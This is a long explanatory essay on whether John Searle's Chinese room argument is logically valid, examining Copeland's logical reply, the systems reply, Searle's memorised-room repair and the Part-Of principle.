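# Does the Chinese room argument contain a logical gap?

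## Searle's argument and what would count as a logical gap

The Chinese room argument is an argument in the philosophy of mind that running a program, however good, can never be enough for a computer to understand anything. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published it in 1980 in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. More than two dozen commentaries appeared with the article, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, well over a hundred papers had followed by the mid-1990s.

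Shaffer (2009) observed in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* that relatively little of this writing deals with the detailed logic of the argument. Whether the logic holds is a separate question from whether Searle is right about computers, since someone can accept his conclusion but think his argument is bad, or reject the conclusion without being able to find the faulty step. Looking for a faulty step requires a statement of the argument that is exact enough to check, and a few terms from logic.

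### Searle's target

By the late 1970s, some researchers in artificial intelligence had begun to say that their programs understood English. Searle took as his example a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories, including questions whose answers were not given in the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) describes a man who orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, any human reader will answer no. If the man is instead pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip, the reader will answer yes. Schank's program reached the same answers by using a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants.

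Searle accepted that the program gave these answers, but he rejected what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer running the right program thereby understands and has a mind. Strong AI, as he defined it, also claims that such programs explain how human beings understand, but that matters less here. He had no objection to what he called weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. He added in a note that Schank himself was not necessarily committed to strong AI. He thought the argument did not depend on the details of Schank's work and applied equally to ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's conversation program of the 1960s, and to any simulation of human thought on a Turing machine, the idealised computer that the British mathematician Alan Turing described.

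### The story of the room

Searle proposed to test strong AI by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked the way all minds work according to the theory. So he imagined doing the computer's job himself.

Searle imagines a man locked in a room who reads English but knows no Chinese, and could not even tell Chinese writing from Japanese. People outside pass him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching its symbols to those in the first by shape alone. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to the symbols in that batch. Unknown to the man, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program.

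In time the programmers become so good at writing rules, and the man so good at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, retells the story with baskets of symbols and a rule book. Someone hands in symbols that ask for the man's favourite colour. He looks up the shapes and hands out symbols that mean it is blue, though he also likes green a lot, without knowing that anyone mentioned colours. He would still pass the Turing test, on which a machine counts as intelligent if an expert cannot distinguish its performance from a person's.

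For contrast, the people outside also give the man stories and questions in English. His English answers are as good as his Chinese ones, but he produces the English ones by knowing what the words mean. Searle thinks the man obviously understands nothing of the Chinese stories. He expected critics to reply that understanding is a matter of degree, and he agreed. He said he understood English well, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all, but that his argument needs only the clear cases at either end.

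Turing had described a person working as a computer before Searle did. His "paper machine" of 1948 was a chess program written in ordinary English, which someone could carry out step by step without knowing how to play chess or even that the symbols were about chess. Searle's argument relies on a person being able to run a program in this way. If a person could not run the program, his failure to understand Chinese would not be evidence about whether running it produces understanding.

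### What Searle does not deny

Searle denies only that something could think *solely* because it runs the right program. He explicitly accepts that machines can think, which he finds obvious because human beings are thinking machines. He also accepts that a man-made machine could think if its makers duplicated whatever it is in the brain that causes thought. They might even be able to do this with a different chemistry, which he regards as an empirical question, like whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. He even grants that a digital computer can think in one sense, because he counts anything that can be correctly described as running a program as a digital computer, and brains fit that description.

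In 1990, Searle defined strong AI more sharply, as the claim that suitably programmed computers must have thoughts, not just that they might, because there is nothing more to thinking than running the program. This makes his task modest in one respect, since he has to show that the program does not guarantee understanding but can leave open whether some computer understands for another reason.

Searle also makes a stronger claim in the 1980 article, that a programmed computer understands what a car or an adding machine understands, "exactly nothing". A premise strong enough to support the modest claim may be too weak to support this one, so a critic has to be clear about which claim they are examining.

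### Three versions of the argument

Searle and his commentators have worded the argument in several ways, and an objection that works against one wording can fail against another. Three wordings cover most of the debate.

In the 1980 article Searle goes directly from the man to every other computer. Set out in steps, the reasoning is this:

1. The man runs the program and understands no Chinese.
2. Any other computer that runs the program has nothing relevant that the man lacks.
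3. So no computer understands Chinese by running the program.

Searle says that in the room he is the computer, and that anything else acting as the computer has "nothing more than I have". He then extends the point to all programs, arguing that a human being could follow any formal rules a programmer devises without understanding anything, so no such rules are sufficient for understanding. "Formal" here means that the rules deal only with the shapes of symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a shorter version from 1999, in which he says that no computer, "qua computer", has anything that the man does not have. "Qua computer" means considered only as a computer, leaving aside its other physical properties.

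The same encyclopedia entry condenses the argument into a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that refutes a claim by drawing a false consequence from it. It runs:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program C for Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to any computing system running it.
2. "I could run C without thereby coming to understand Chinese."
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

A program for Chinese is a program for conversing fluently in Chinese, and a computing system is anything, human or otherwise, that can run a program, so the man counts as one. The first premise only states what strong AI is, and the story of the room supports the second. The entry adds that "there is a program" may have to mean "there could be a program", which would make the argument one about possibility and necessity. It also notes that a great deal depends on what exactly is supposed to gain the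 understanding. Schank was not consistent about this. The title of a 1978 paper of his attributes understanding to the computer, while the text attributes it to the program.

Ten years after the original article, Searle set out a derivation from what he called axioms:

- Axiom 1. Programs are formal, which is to say syntactic.
- Axiom 2. Minds have semantics, in the form of mental contents.
- Axiom 3. By itself, syntax is "neither constitutive of nor sufficient for" semantics.
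- Conclusion 1. So programs do not constitute minds and are not sufficient for them.

Syntax is the shapes of symbols together with the rules for handling them, and semantics is what the symbols mean. Searle supports Axiom 1 with the kind of instruction a Turing machine follows, such as printing a 0, moving one square to the left and erasing a 1. Such an instruction doesn't specify what the 0 or the 1 stands for, and a programmer may let them stand for anything. It doesn't specify a material either, so the same program can run on silicon or on beer cans strung together with wire. Searle illustrates Axiom 2 with a thought about the last presidential election. The words that go through his mind are about the election only because he attaches meanings to them. In Axiom 3, "constitutive of" expresses a closer tie than "sufficient for". Syntax would be constitutive of semantics if having meanings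 were nothing more than having symbols and rules.

Searle later added a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds, and drew further conclusions from it about the causal powers an artificial brain would need. Strong AI is already false if Conclusion 1 is true, so the question of a logical gap mostly concerns the derivation of Conclusion 1.

In the other two versions, the room directly supplies the premise that someone runs the program and fails to understand. In this version, the room is usually read as support for Axiom 3, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* reports. Searle himself says both that the room demonstrated Axiom 3 and that the axiom is, at one level, true by definition.

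### Valid, sound, and two ways of falling short

An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are. "All buses on this route stop at the station, and the 14 is on this route, so the 14 stops at the station" is valid. If some buses on the route no longer stop there, the first premise is false, but the argument is still valid because the conclusion still follows from the premises. A sound argument is valid and has only true premises, so in that case the argument about the 14 would be valid but unsound.

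An invalid argument can have true premises and a true conclusion. For example, every statement in "Some birds cannot fly, and penguins are birds, so penguins cannot fly" is true, but the argument is invalid because the same reasoning would also prove that sparrows cannot fly. Finding an invalid step in Searle's argument therefore does not show that his conclusion is false or give a reason to think that computers understand.

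People seldom state all their premises. "It is Monday, so the museum is shut" is invalid as it stands, but nobody minds because everyone supplies the missing premise that the museum shuts on Mondays. A bridging premise is a missing premise that an argument needs for its conclusion to follow. Bridging premises are harmless when everyone accepts them, but disagreements in philosophy are often entirely about them.

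An argument begs the question when it uses a premise that only someone who already accepts the conclusion would grant. "You can trust Tom, because Tom says so himself" is an example: only a person who trusts Tom already will take his word for it. (In everyday English "begs the question" has come to mean "raises the question". Philosophers keep to the older sense.)

### Possible worlds

Both strong AI and Searle's denial of it are claims about what could be so and what must be so. Philosophers call such claims modal and usually analyze them using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. The actual world is one of them, and another is just like it except that you drank tea this morning instead of coffee. Something is possible if it is true in at least one possible world and necessary if it is true in all of them. Lisbon is the capital of Portugal, but not necessarily,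 since the Portuguese could have chosen Porto. A triangle necessarily has three sides, since it has three sides in every world. Possible worlds are a way of keeping track of "could" and "must", and using them doesn't require believing that they exist somewhere like distant planets.

Whether something "could" happen depends on the kind of possibility meant. Running a mile in ten seconds is physically impossible for a human, but it is logically possible, because a story in which someone does so contains no contradiction. The Chinese room may likewise be logically possible but physically impossible. Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, thinks a person probably could not work through such a complex program by hand, because the man would be far too slow on paper and would make too many mistakes in his head.

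One thing is sufficient for another when the first cannot occur without the second. Being a square is sufficient for having four sides, since no possible world contains a square without four sides. Letting go of a stone above the ground is sufficient for its falling only in a weaker sense, because in some possible worlds the laws of nature are different and the stone floats. Part of the dispute over Searle's argument is how strong the "cannot" has to be when the subject is programs and understanding.

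On either reading, a claim that one thing is sufficient for another is false if the first occurs without the second in even one of the possible worlds that count. An imaginary room can therefore serve as a counterexample. If strong AI is the claim that whatever runs the right program must understand, then one possible system that runs it without understanding would refute the claim, and Searle does not need to build that system. He does need the man in the room to be the system that runs the program. Many critics think that the man is only part of that system, and that it also includes the rule book, the stored symbols and the working notes.

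### Four complaints that are often run together

Searle wrote that anyone who rejects his central theses should specify precisely which axioms and derivations they are challenging. Hauser quotes this demand at the start of his paper. It is a fair demand, because critics call the argument fallacious, question-begging, equivocal and unsound, sometimes all within a few pages, and these are different faults that require different evidence.

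A critic may object that a step in Searle's argument does not follow. This is a charge of invalidity in the strict sense, and the critic can prove it by describing a case in which the premises are all true and the conclusion is false. The case must be consistent, but it need not be real or even likely. The critic can stay neutral on whether any computer understands anything, because a successful objection shows only that Searle's premises leave the question open.

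Another critic may add the missing step to the argument as a premise and then object that the premise is false. Any argument can be made valid this way, if only by adding "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion". The dispute is then about whether the added premise is true. Two critics can therefore see the same weakness and still disagree about whether the argument is valid, because one is judging the argument as Searle wrote it and the other is judging a completed version. Shaffer uses the phrase "logical hole" in his title, but he reconstructs the argument with its premises filled in, calls the result "obviously valid", and attacks a premise. A critic of this kind has more to prove. To show that the argument is unsound, he must show that the premise is false. If he only raises doubts about it, he can conclude only that Searle has not established his conclusion.

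Another complaint is equivocation, where a word changes its meaning between one line and the next. An example is "She keeps her savings at the bank, and the bank is under water every spring, so her savings are under water every spring." If "bank" means the lender throughout, the statement about the water is false. If it means the lender in one place and the riverside in the other, both premises can be true but the conclusion does not follow. Once someone fixes the meanings, an argument that equivocates has either a false premise or an invalid step on each reading, and the critic should say which. This takes some care with the Chinese room, since "program", "syntax", "understand" and "strong AI" all have more than one use.

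Begging the question is a different fault from invalidity, because an argument that begs the question can be valid and even sound. "Computers do not understand, so computers do not understand" is valid, but it gives someone who doubts the conclusion no reason to accept it. Both sides in this debate make the charge. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made it against Searle's claim that uninterpreted symbols are not the same thing as mental contents. Searle answered that he had not argued for the claim at length because he takes it to be a logical truth, and he offered a short argument to show it. Suppose that the man, out of boredom, reads the Chinese symbols as moves in a game of chess, while a bystander at the window reads them as predictions about the stock market. Searle says that nothing in the shuffling of the symbols makes any one of these readings the right one, so the shuffling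 cannot by itself contain a meaning. Ten years earlier, he had made the same charge against the systems reply, which holds that the system understands Chinese although the man does not. He said that its supporters insist without argument that the system must understand.

The charge that the argument begs the question is hard to settle because it depends on the audience as well as the argument. A premise that Searle finds too obvious to defend may be one that a believer in strong AI has no reason to accept. Calling an argument question-begging also does not identify a step that fails.

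Only one of the four complaints, that a step does not follow, is a charge of invalidity, and the philosopher Jack Copeland makes it most plainly. Damper reports in *The Chinese Room Argument* that, for Copeland, the man's failure to understand Chinese does not entail that the whole room fails to understand it, just as a clerk's having no taxable assets in Japan does not entail that his firm has none. Shaffer objects to an unstated premise, which he considers far too strong a claim about what is possible. In *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, Nute (2011) defends Searle by arguing that Shaffer misreads the modal scope of a major premise, that is, how much of the premise its "possibly" or "necessarily" governs. Hauser finds the derivation from axioms invalid when he reads it simply and unsound when he reads it modally, and he also accuses Searle of equivocating on "strong AI" and "causal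 powers". The Churchlands say that Searle begs the question. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks that the argument looks valid and that it defeats the systems reply. Damper faults the story rather than the logic, because it leaves so much unsaid that each reader completes it differently.

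## The step from the man to the whole system

Copeland attacks one step in the Chinese room argument, from the man to the computer. Searle says that the man does not understand Chinese, and infers that no computer understands it by running the same program. Copeland grants the claim about the man but denies that anything about the computer follows from it. He made this criticism in a book and an article in 1993, and again in a chapter in 2002. When Shaffer criticised the Chinese room argument in 2009, Copeland's book was the only earlier work he knew of that dealt with the argument's logic specifically and in detail.

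### Copeland's charge

Copeland (1993), in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, calls the man Joe Soap and gives him a printed copy of the program. Joe does by hand every operation on ones and zeros that a computer would do, using a table to convert Chinese characters into binary and back. He passes his answers out through a slot in the wall. As Copeland reports Searle's reasoning, Joe has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, so if Joe still understands no Chinese, neither does the computer.

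Copeland takes care not to understate the argument. Some philosophers assumed that the program in the room was just a giant table pairing Chinese questions with Chinese answers. They objected that Searle was telling people what they already knew, because nobody believes such a table could understand anything. Copeland replies that Searle's argument does not depend on the details of the program, and that Schank's program, which Searle used as his example, did not work that way.

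Copeland's own complaint is that the story has two main characters, the man and the system he is part of, and Searle pays attention only to the man. Searle asks the man whether all this symbol handling has produced any understanding, and the man says no. Copeland thinks this is the wrong question, since what matters is whether the system understands. Asking the system would not help either, because the answer from the slot would be yes, and nobody in this dispute can take the slot's output at face value.

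In Copeland's analysis, the argument comes down to one premise and one conclusion:

- Premise: however much the man handles the symbols, this does not enable him to understand Chinese.
- Conclusion: however much the man handles the symbols, this does not enable the system to understand Chinese.

The premise is about the man, and the conclusion is about a larger system that contains him. To show that the conclusion does not follow, Copeland compares the argument with the inference that because Bill, a cleaner, has never sold pyjamas to Korea, the company he works for has never done so either. This is obviously bad reasoning, because the company may have an export department. The 2002 chapter replaces Bill with a clerk who has no taxable assets in Japan.

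Searle did reason in this way in print, so it is fair to attribute the step to him. In *Can Computers Think?*, a chapter of his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science*, he considers the suggestion that the man is only the central processing unit, the part of a computer that carries out the instructions. He accepts the description for the sake of the discussion and says that, as the central processing unit, he has no way of working out what the symbols mean, "but then neither does the whole system". The man's ignorance alone would not be enough to show this about the system. Searle's reason is that the system has no way to get from syntax to semantics, and that reason needs separate treatment.

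### Why this is not the systems reply

The systems reply sounds much like Copeland's objection. Searle heard it when he presented the argument at various universities, before he published the 1980 article. By Searle's account, its supporters say that the understanding belongs to a whole system, which includes the man's ledger of rules, his scratch paper and pencils, and his banks of Chinese symbols.

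The systems reply has had many supporters, including the philosophers Ned Block and Daniel Dennett. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a bolder version from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who said in 2002 that a system with the apparent capacity to understand Chinese "would have to, indeed, understand Chinese".

Searle found the systems reply so implausible that he was embarrassed to answer it. He thought that if a person does not understand Chinese, only someone in the grip of an ideology would believe that the person and some "bits of paper" might understand it together. He also said that the reply begs the question. The only reason he could find for crediting the system with understanding was that it would pass the Turing test by fooling native speakers, but he had told the story of the room partly to show that passing this test does not guarantee understanding. This is a fair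 complaint against Kurzweil, who treats fluent conversation as a guarantee of understanding.

Copeland thinks Searle is right about this, and he names Block as someone who makes the question-begging reply. But he thinks his own objection escapes the complaint because it contains no claim that the system understands. In the 2002 chapter he named it the logical reply and described it, in words Damper quotes, as "a point about entailment". One statement entails another when the second must be true if the first is. Copeland says only that the statement about the man does not entail the statement about the system, which leaves open whether the statement about the system is true. He agrees with Searle that Schank's program understood nothing, but he rejects Searle's argument for that conclusion.

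Such a combination of views is ordinary. A juror may decide that a blurred photograph does not show that the accused was in the house, while privately suspecting that he was. It would be odd to accuse this juror of assuming the man's innocence without argument, because he has not assumed it. Similarly, Searle's complaint that his critics insist without argument that the system must understand Chinese does not apply to Copeland, who does not insist on it.

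The logical reply and the systems reply are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Copeland among those who press the systems reply, and says he appears to endorse it when he discusses the Chinese gym, Searle's later version with many people instead of one man. But in the passage it quotes, Copeland claims only that "there is no entailment" from the individual players' failure to understand Chinese to the failure of the whole. This is the logical reply again, and someone could accept it while being sure that the gym understood nothing.

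The two replies therefore need different defences. A supporter of the systems reply has to explain how the man, the books and the notes together produce understanding. Copeland does not need to explain this. To answer him, Searle would have to show why the man's failure to understand means that the system does not understand either.

### Is the parallel a fair one?

Damper calls the argument from the clerk's assets "clearly fallacious". An organisation can have taxable assets because company law created that kind of organisation to act as a proxy for an individual. Nothing like this is true of the Chinese room. He is right about the difference, since legislation can determine what a company owns but can't make a room understand Chinese.

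But Copeland uses the company to show that a whole can have a property that one of its parts lacks, not as evidence that rooms can understand things. Examples that have nothing to do with law work just as well. A ship floats, for instance, though its steel rudder would sink if it came loose. A pattern of reasoning that leads from a true premise to a false conclusion about ships or companies is invalid, however little either resembles the Chinese room.

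A better objection is close to Damper's. An argument can have the same pattern as a bad one, yet its conclusion may still follow because of what the argument is about. "The gate is not white all over, and it is part of the fence, so the fence is not white all over" has the same pattern as the argument about Bill, but its conclusion must be true if its premises are, because of what it is to be white all over. So the pyjamas and the assets show that the pattern alone does not guarantee the conclusion. They leave open whether understanding Chinese is like selling pyjamas, which a company can do even if its cleaner doesn't, or like being white all over, which a whole cannot be if one of its parts isn't.

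No single neuron understands English, but a person made partly of neurons does, so a part's failure to understand does not by itself show that the whole fails to understand. Searle does not dispute this. When Paul and Patricia Churchland suggested that a big enough Chinese gym might have mental features that its members lack, as a brain has features that its neurons lack, he replied that this was of course possible, but that it would have nothing to do with computation.

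A defender of Searle may object that neurons are the wrong comparison. A neuron cannot understand anything, so its failure to understand English is no surprise, whereas the man has a mind and would surely notice if he were producing an understanding of Chinese. A 1984 example by the philosopher David Cole, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, addresses this objection. Cole imagines that each of his own neurons is conscious and aware of being doused with chemicals, of firing, and of squirting chemicals at its neighbours. The neurons would find it implausible that this activity was producing someone who understands English. They would be even less likely to believe it if they could think only in Chinese, but they would be wrong. The example and the room are both far-fetched, but anyone who allows both has a case in which every part is conscious and fails to understand English while the whole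 understands it.

Cole also gives a reason to doubt that the man is a good witness. If the people outside ask in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will not be the man's, because his height, breakfast, beliefs and memories have no influence on what comes out of the slot. In Searle's 1990 version of the story, the man hands out symbols that mean his favourite colour is blue, though he may hate blue. Cole concludes that if anyone in the room understands the question about colours, it is somebody other than the man. This does not prove that there is anybody else, and a defender of Searle will say that there is only a program that prints sentences about a person who does not exist. But the defender would have to show that separately, since the man's ignorance of Chinese is compatible with both descriptions.

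Turing's paper chess program is a much closer parallel to the room than a company is. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a man who has never heard of chess following the program in a closed room and pushing slips with symbols such as "N-KB3" under the door. The people outside take these for chess moves and reply with their own. If he wins, his opponents have lost a game of chess, even though he does not know how to play. It seems at least as natural to say that the man and the program together played chess as to say that nothing did.

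A defender of the argument may be right that playing chess is only a matter of producing good moves, while understanding is a matter of what goes on inside. But in saying so, the defender concedes that the step from the man to the system fails for chess. If the step works for Chinese, it works because of some special fact about understanding, and the defender has to say what that fact is.

### A systems reply that says "could"

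Damper also doubts that Copeland's reply is new. The systems reply has many versions, and he thinks Copeland considers only a narrow one, in which the system definitely understands. If supporters of the systems reply say instead that intelligence *could* reside in the system as a whole, Damper thinks their reply already contains Copeland's.

Whether Damper is right depends on what "could" means. In "the keys could be in the car", it means that nothing the speaker knows rules this out, whereas in "the car could do 200 kilometres an hour", it attributes an ability to the car. If supporters of the systems reply use "could" in the first sense, they are saying that Searle's premise does not rule out that the system understands Chinese. That is the logical reply, so in this case Damper is right that the two coincide. Searle's complaint that the systems reply begs the question then fails against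 this version as well, since its supporters no longer insist that the system understands.

If they use the word as people use it about the car, they are claiming that a system can come to understand Chinese by running a program, which is a substantial claim about programs and minds. If it is true, the step from the man to the system is invalid, because a system could understand Chinese while the man inside it does not. But Copeland needs only the weaker claim that a description of such a system contains no contradiction, and even a person who thinks that no real machine will ever understand anything can agree with that. Shaffer later defended a systems reply that makes a claim about what is possible, and he had to argue for that possibility.

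Damper's objection is therefore about how to classify Copeland's reply, which could be old and still be correct. Even Harnad, who sides with Searle against the systems reply and calls the attempts to rescue it ad hoc, concedes a point that helps Copeland. Harnad is discussing the version of the room where the man does everything in his head, and some critics say that a second system inside the man would understand. He remarks that such speculations "show only that the CRA [Chinese room argument] is not a proof", and Damper suspects that supporters of the systems reply would heartily agree. Copeland's logical reply amounts to the same verdict on the original version.

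### Does the man have everything a computer has?

A more promising defense of Searle is that Copeland has left out a premise, Searle's claim in 1980 and again in 1999 that a computer has nothing the man lacks. The 1984 chapter limits this claim to what a computer has because it runs a program. Copeland includes something like it when he retells the story, saying that Joe has done everything a computer does, but he omits it from his single-premise version of the argument. With the missing premise restored, the argument again has two premises: the man runs the program and does not understand Chinese, and whatever a computer has just by running the program, the man has too.

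The argument for Searle's conclusion about computers is now valid. Suppose some computer came to understand Chinese just by running the program. By the second premise, the man would then understand Chinese too, but by the first premise he does not. Copeland's parallel cases don't work against this version, because nobody would add to the story about Bill the premise that he has whatever his company has.

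Believers in strong AI also seem to have to accept the added premise. On their view, anything that runs the right program understands, whether it is made of silicon chips or beer cans. So if the man is running the program, he ought to understand Chinese. Searle would then be using his opponents' own theory against them, and he would not need to reason from a part to a whole.

All of this depends on the man being what runs the program. An electronic computer has a processor that carries out instructions and a memory that holds the program, the data and intermediate results. In the room, the man does the processor's work, the rule book contains the program, the baskets of symbols contain the data, and the intermediate results are on scratch paper. In the 1990 article, Searle calls the rule book the program, the baskets the database and himself the computer. In the 1984 chapter, he describes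 himself as the central processing unit, which is only one part of a computer.

An older use of the word "computer" favours Searle. During the Second World War, people still used it for a person who calculated by following instructions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Turing wrote instructions for such workers to help break German codes. In that sense the man in the room is a computer, and the books and paper are his equipment. But the machines that strong AI is about contain this equipment, and no one who says that such a machine understands stories means that its processor would understand them without the memory.

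If the man alone corresponds to the computer, the second premise is doubtful, because a computer running the program contains the program and a memory, and the man contains neither. Without his rule book, he could not answer a single question. If the man with his books and notes corresponds to the computer, both premises have to be reworded to match. The second is then very plausible, but the first now says that the man with his books and notes does not understand Chinese. Searle's evidence for the first premise was that the man himself is aware of understanding nothing, and to extend this to the man with his books and notes, Searle needs the step that Copeland attacked. The story of the room therefore supports the first premise only on the reading that makes the second doubtful.

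A defender can reply that the books and notes make no difference, because the man can read every rule and so, in a sense, has everything a computer has. Searle plainly thought so, which is why he called them bits of paper. In a later exchange with Dennett in The New York Review of Books, he explained that he used the phrase as a reminder that the paper adds nothing to the neurophysiological powers of the man's brain. Dennett answered that nobody had said it did, and that the claim was that the whole system can understand. Dennett is right about what the systems reply claims.

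"Bits of paper" is also an odd name for a rule book that can produce conversation indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Damper reports that his students find it especially persuasive that any intelligence in the room resides in the manual, which a knowledgeable engineer wrote. They may be wrong, since a manual can't answer questions on its own. But the book's irrelevance is evidently not obvious to everyone, so an argument that depends on it needs to include a reason for accepting it.

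Searle could defend the step from the man to the system with his view that brains produce understanding through their particular biology. The only brain in the room is the man's, and paper has no such powers, so if that brain does not understand Chinese, nothing in the room does. Adding this view as a premise would make the argument valid. But supporters of strong AI, whom the argument is supposed to refute, would reject the premise because they hold that the program matters and the material does not. The argument would therefore beg the question against them.

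Searle gives another reason in the 1990 article, where he says the systems reply fails "on purely logical grounds". He thinks that shuffling symbols does not by itself give any access to what they mean, whether it is the person or the whole room that shuffles them. Here he applies one general principle, that symbols and rules are not enough for meaning, to both the man and the system, whereas the argument Copeland criticised inferred the system's failure from the man's. If the principle is true, Searle can apply it to the system directly, whatever the man understands. He comes close to saying this in the 1984 chapter, when he writes that the point of the story is to "remind us of a fact that we knew all along". A reminder is of little use to someone who never accepted the fact, so the principle would need a defence that does not rely on the man.

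Searle also kept the argument centred on the man by supposing that the man memorises the books and notes, so that they are no longer outside him, and leaves the room.

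## Searle's repair: the man who memorises the room

A critic can suspect that the books and papers contribute something as long as they lie outside the man. Searle removed them in his 1980 answer to the systems reply. The man memorises the rules in the ledger and all the Chinese symbols, and does all the calculations in his head. He no longer needs the room, so Searle lets him work outdoors. Everything that belonged to the system is now inside the man, who still understands no Chinese. Searle infers that the system does not understand it either, "because the system is just a part of him".

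Suppose someone in the street hands this man a card with the story of the burned hamburger and a question about it, all in Chinese. He recalls the rules for those shapes, follows them, and draws the symbols that mean "No, he did not eat it". If a friend then asks him in English what the card was about, he has no idea. He does not even know that any of the shapes means "hamburger".

Much of this version's appeal comes from the idea that memorising a rule book should not destroy any understanding that was there before. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares it with a later example from Clark and Chalmers, in which Otto, who has lost much of his memory, makes up for it by writing things in notebooks and looking them up. If Otto can regain an ability by moving information out of his head, then a man who moves a rule book into his head should gain whatever abilities he and the book had together. The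 man in Searle's story memorises everything and still does not understand Chinese, which suggests that he and the book did not understand it together either.

The man does gain the ability to answer Chinese questions without a book. But unless he would inherit any understanding the original system had, the comparison with Otto does not show that the system understood nothing. Whether he would inherit it depends on how he and the system are related once he has memorised it.

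### The two premises Searle needs

Copeland finds in Searle's answer the bridging premises that the original argument lacked. With both of them written in, the argument runs:

1. The man cannot understand Chinese.
2. The system is part of the man. This is Copeland's premise (a).
3. If the man cannot understand Chinese, no part of him can understand it. This is Copeland's premise (b).
4. So the system cannot understand Chinese.

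This argument is valid. If the system understood Chinese, then by premise (a) part of the man would understand it. But by premise (b) no part of him can, because he cannot understand it himself. Copeland treats premise (b) as one case of what he calls Searle's Part-Of principle. This general principle holds that if someone cannot do something, no part of him can.

The memorised room therefore reverses the direction of the reasoning. In the original room, Searle reasoned from the man to the system he was part of. Now the system is part of the man, so Searle reasons from whole to part. Copeland's comparison with a cleaner and his company no longer fits, because the company is not part of the cleaner. But reasoning from whole to part can also fail. For example, a piano cannot fit through a letterbox, although any of its screws can.

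Searle uses the Part-Of principle more than once without defending it or stating it separately. He says that someone could have the right program without understanding anything, and infers that the same is true of the systems that together make up that person. This inference is justified only if no part of a person can understand something the person does not.

Searle uses the principle again to answer critics who proposed a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. He replaces the simulated brain with water pipes, one connection for each synapse, and has the man open and close the valves according to English instructions. If someone thinks the man and the pipes together might understand Chinese, Searle replies that the man could in principle memorise the structure of the pipes and do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination. If premises (a) and (b)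 do not hold up, this answer fails along with the answer to the systems reply.

### The man in the cellar

Copeland thinks the Part-Of principle is easy to refute. He imagines fanatical AI researchers who kidnap a man to run a program on his brain tissue. They imprint the program on a small area of his cortex without removing or damaging any tissue, and wire him to a keyboard and a screen. The cortex has so much spare capacity that he keeps all his own abilities.

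The program proves theorems of tense logic, which deals with past, present and future. The researchers type in a formula, and a proof appears on the screen. The man watches, but the formulas and proofs are meaningless symbols to him. He cannot prove the formulas, although a part of him can. If Copeland has described the case correctly, the Part-Of principle is false.

A defender of Searle could deny that the tissue proves anything, and say that it only produces marks that the researchers read as proofs. Searle makes the same claim about computers, whose apparent understanding he locates in the people who program and use them. But the Part-Of principle, as Copeland states it, covers every ability, including those that require no understanding, such as getting a correct proof onto a screen. The tissue can do this and the man cannot, so the principle is false even if Searle is right about computers.

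According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Copeland's 2002 chapter compares a possible Chinese speaker inside the man's head to the modules in human brains that solve tensor equations when people catch cricket balls. Most people who can catch a ball could not solve such equations on paper. So if the brain really does solve them, almost every cricketer has a part that can do something he cannot. The weak point is the word "solve", because a ball's flight also obeys certain equations without the ball solving them. Whether a brain module calculates or only behaves as if it did is a question for the science of vision, and the example works if the module calculates.

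Copeland concludes that the repaired argument is valid but unsound. That is right if the general principle is one of its premises. But the argument needs only the conditional about this man and Chinese, which is one instance of the principle and can be true even if the principle is false. "All birds can fly" is false because of penguins, but it is still true that if a swallow is a bird, it can fly. So the man in the cellar does not show that the memorised system understands Chinese, or even that it might.

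The case removes the reason for believing premise (b). Without the general principle behind it, premise (b) is only the claim that if this man cannot understand Chinese, no part of him can. Since everyone in the debate so far grants that he cannot, accepting the premise amounts to accepting that no part of him understands Chinese. Anyone who thinks a part of him might understand it will ask for a reason, which the principle was supposed to provide.

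### Whether it matters that the cases are strange

Damper calls the story of the hijacked brain, which he takes from Copeland's 1993 book, "totally implausible". In his account, the researchers use the tissue to solve tensor equations. He also says it is easy to share Harnad's low opinion of such inventions. In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, Harnad (2001) calls it "heroics" to suggest that memorising the rules might produce a second mind in the man's head, one that understands Chinese without his knowing it. He remarks that such speculation could save even creationism.

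How much this matters depends on what a defender uses the Part-Of principle for. In a deduction, the principle has to hold without exception, so a single consistent counterexample refutes it, however odd. Similarly, a claim that no number of a certain kind exists is false if a mathematician finds one, even if that number is enormous and has no practical use.

The principle might instead be a rule of thumb about actual people. In that case the man in the cellar does not count against it, because nobody has ever been in his position. But nobody has ever memorised a program that could pass for a native speaker of Chinese either, and Damper himself puts an exclamation mark after "simply" when he reports that Searle could simply memorise the manual. A defender who sets the cellar aside because the rule covers only ordinary people must therefore also set aside the memorised room, which is the case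 the argument is about.

Harnad grants that the argument is not a proof, but he says that its conclusion is "the only plausible prediction based on what we know". That prediction is reasonable for the memorising man, but it rests on evidence and could turn out wrong, whereas the repaired argument was meant to rule out a second mind entirely. If Copeland's cases are consistent, they show that the argument does not rule one out, however unlikely a second mind may be.

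### A principle about understanding alone

Searle might give up the general principle and keep a narrower one: if someone cannot understand a language, no part of him can understand it. The examples of proving theorems and catching balls would then be irrelevant.

Copeland doubts that this will work. He thinks the principle fails for any ability, as long as some subsystem of a person has that ability and its output goes straight to the outside world. To cover other mental abilities, he imagines that researchers get a man's liver to emulate a brain. The liver stays in the man's body, and equipment carries questions in and answers out. The liver could then have any mental ability while the man lacks it.

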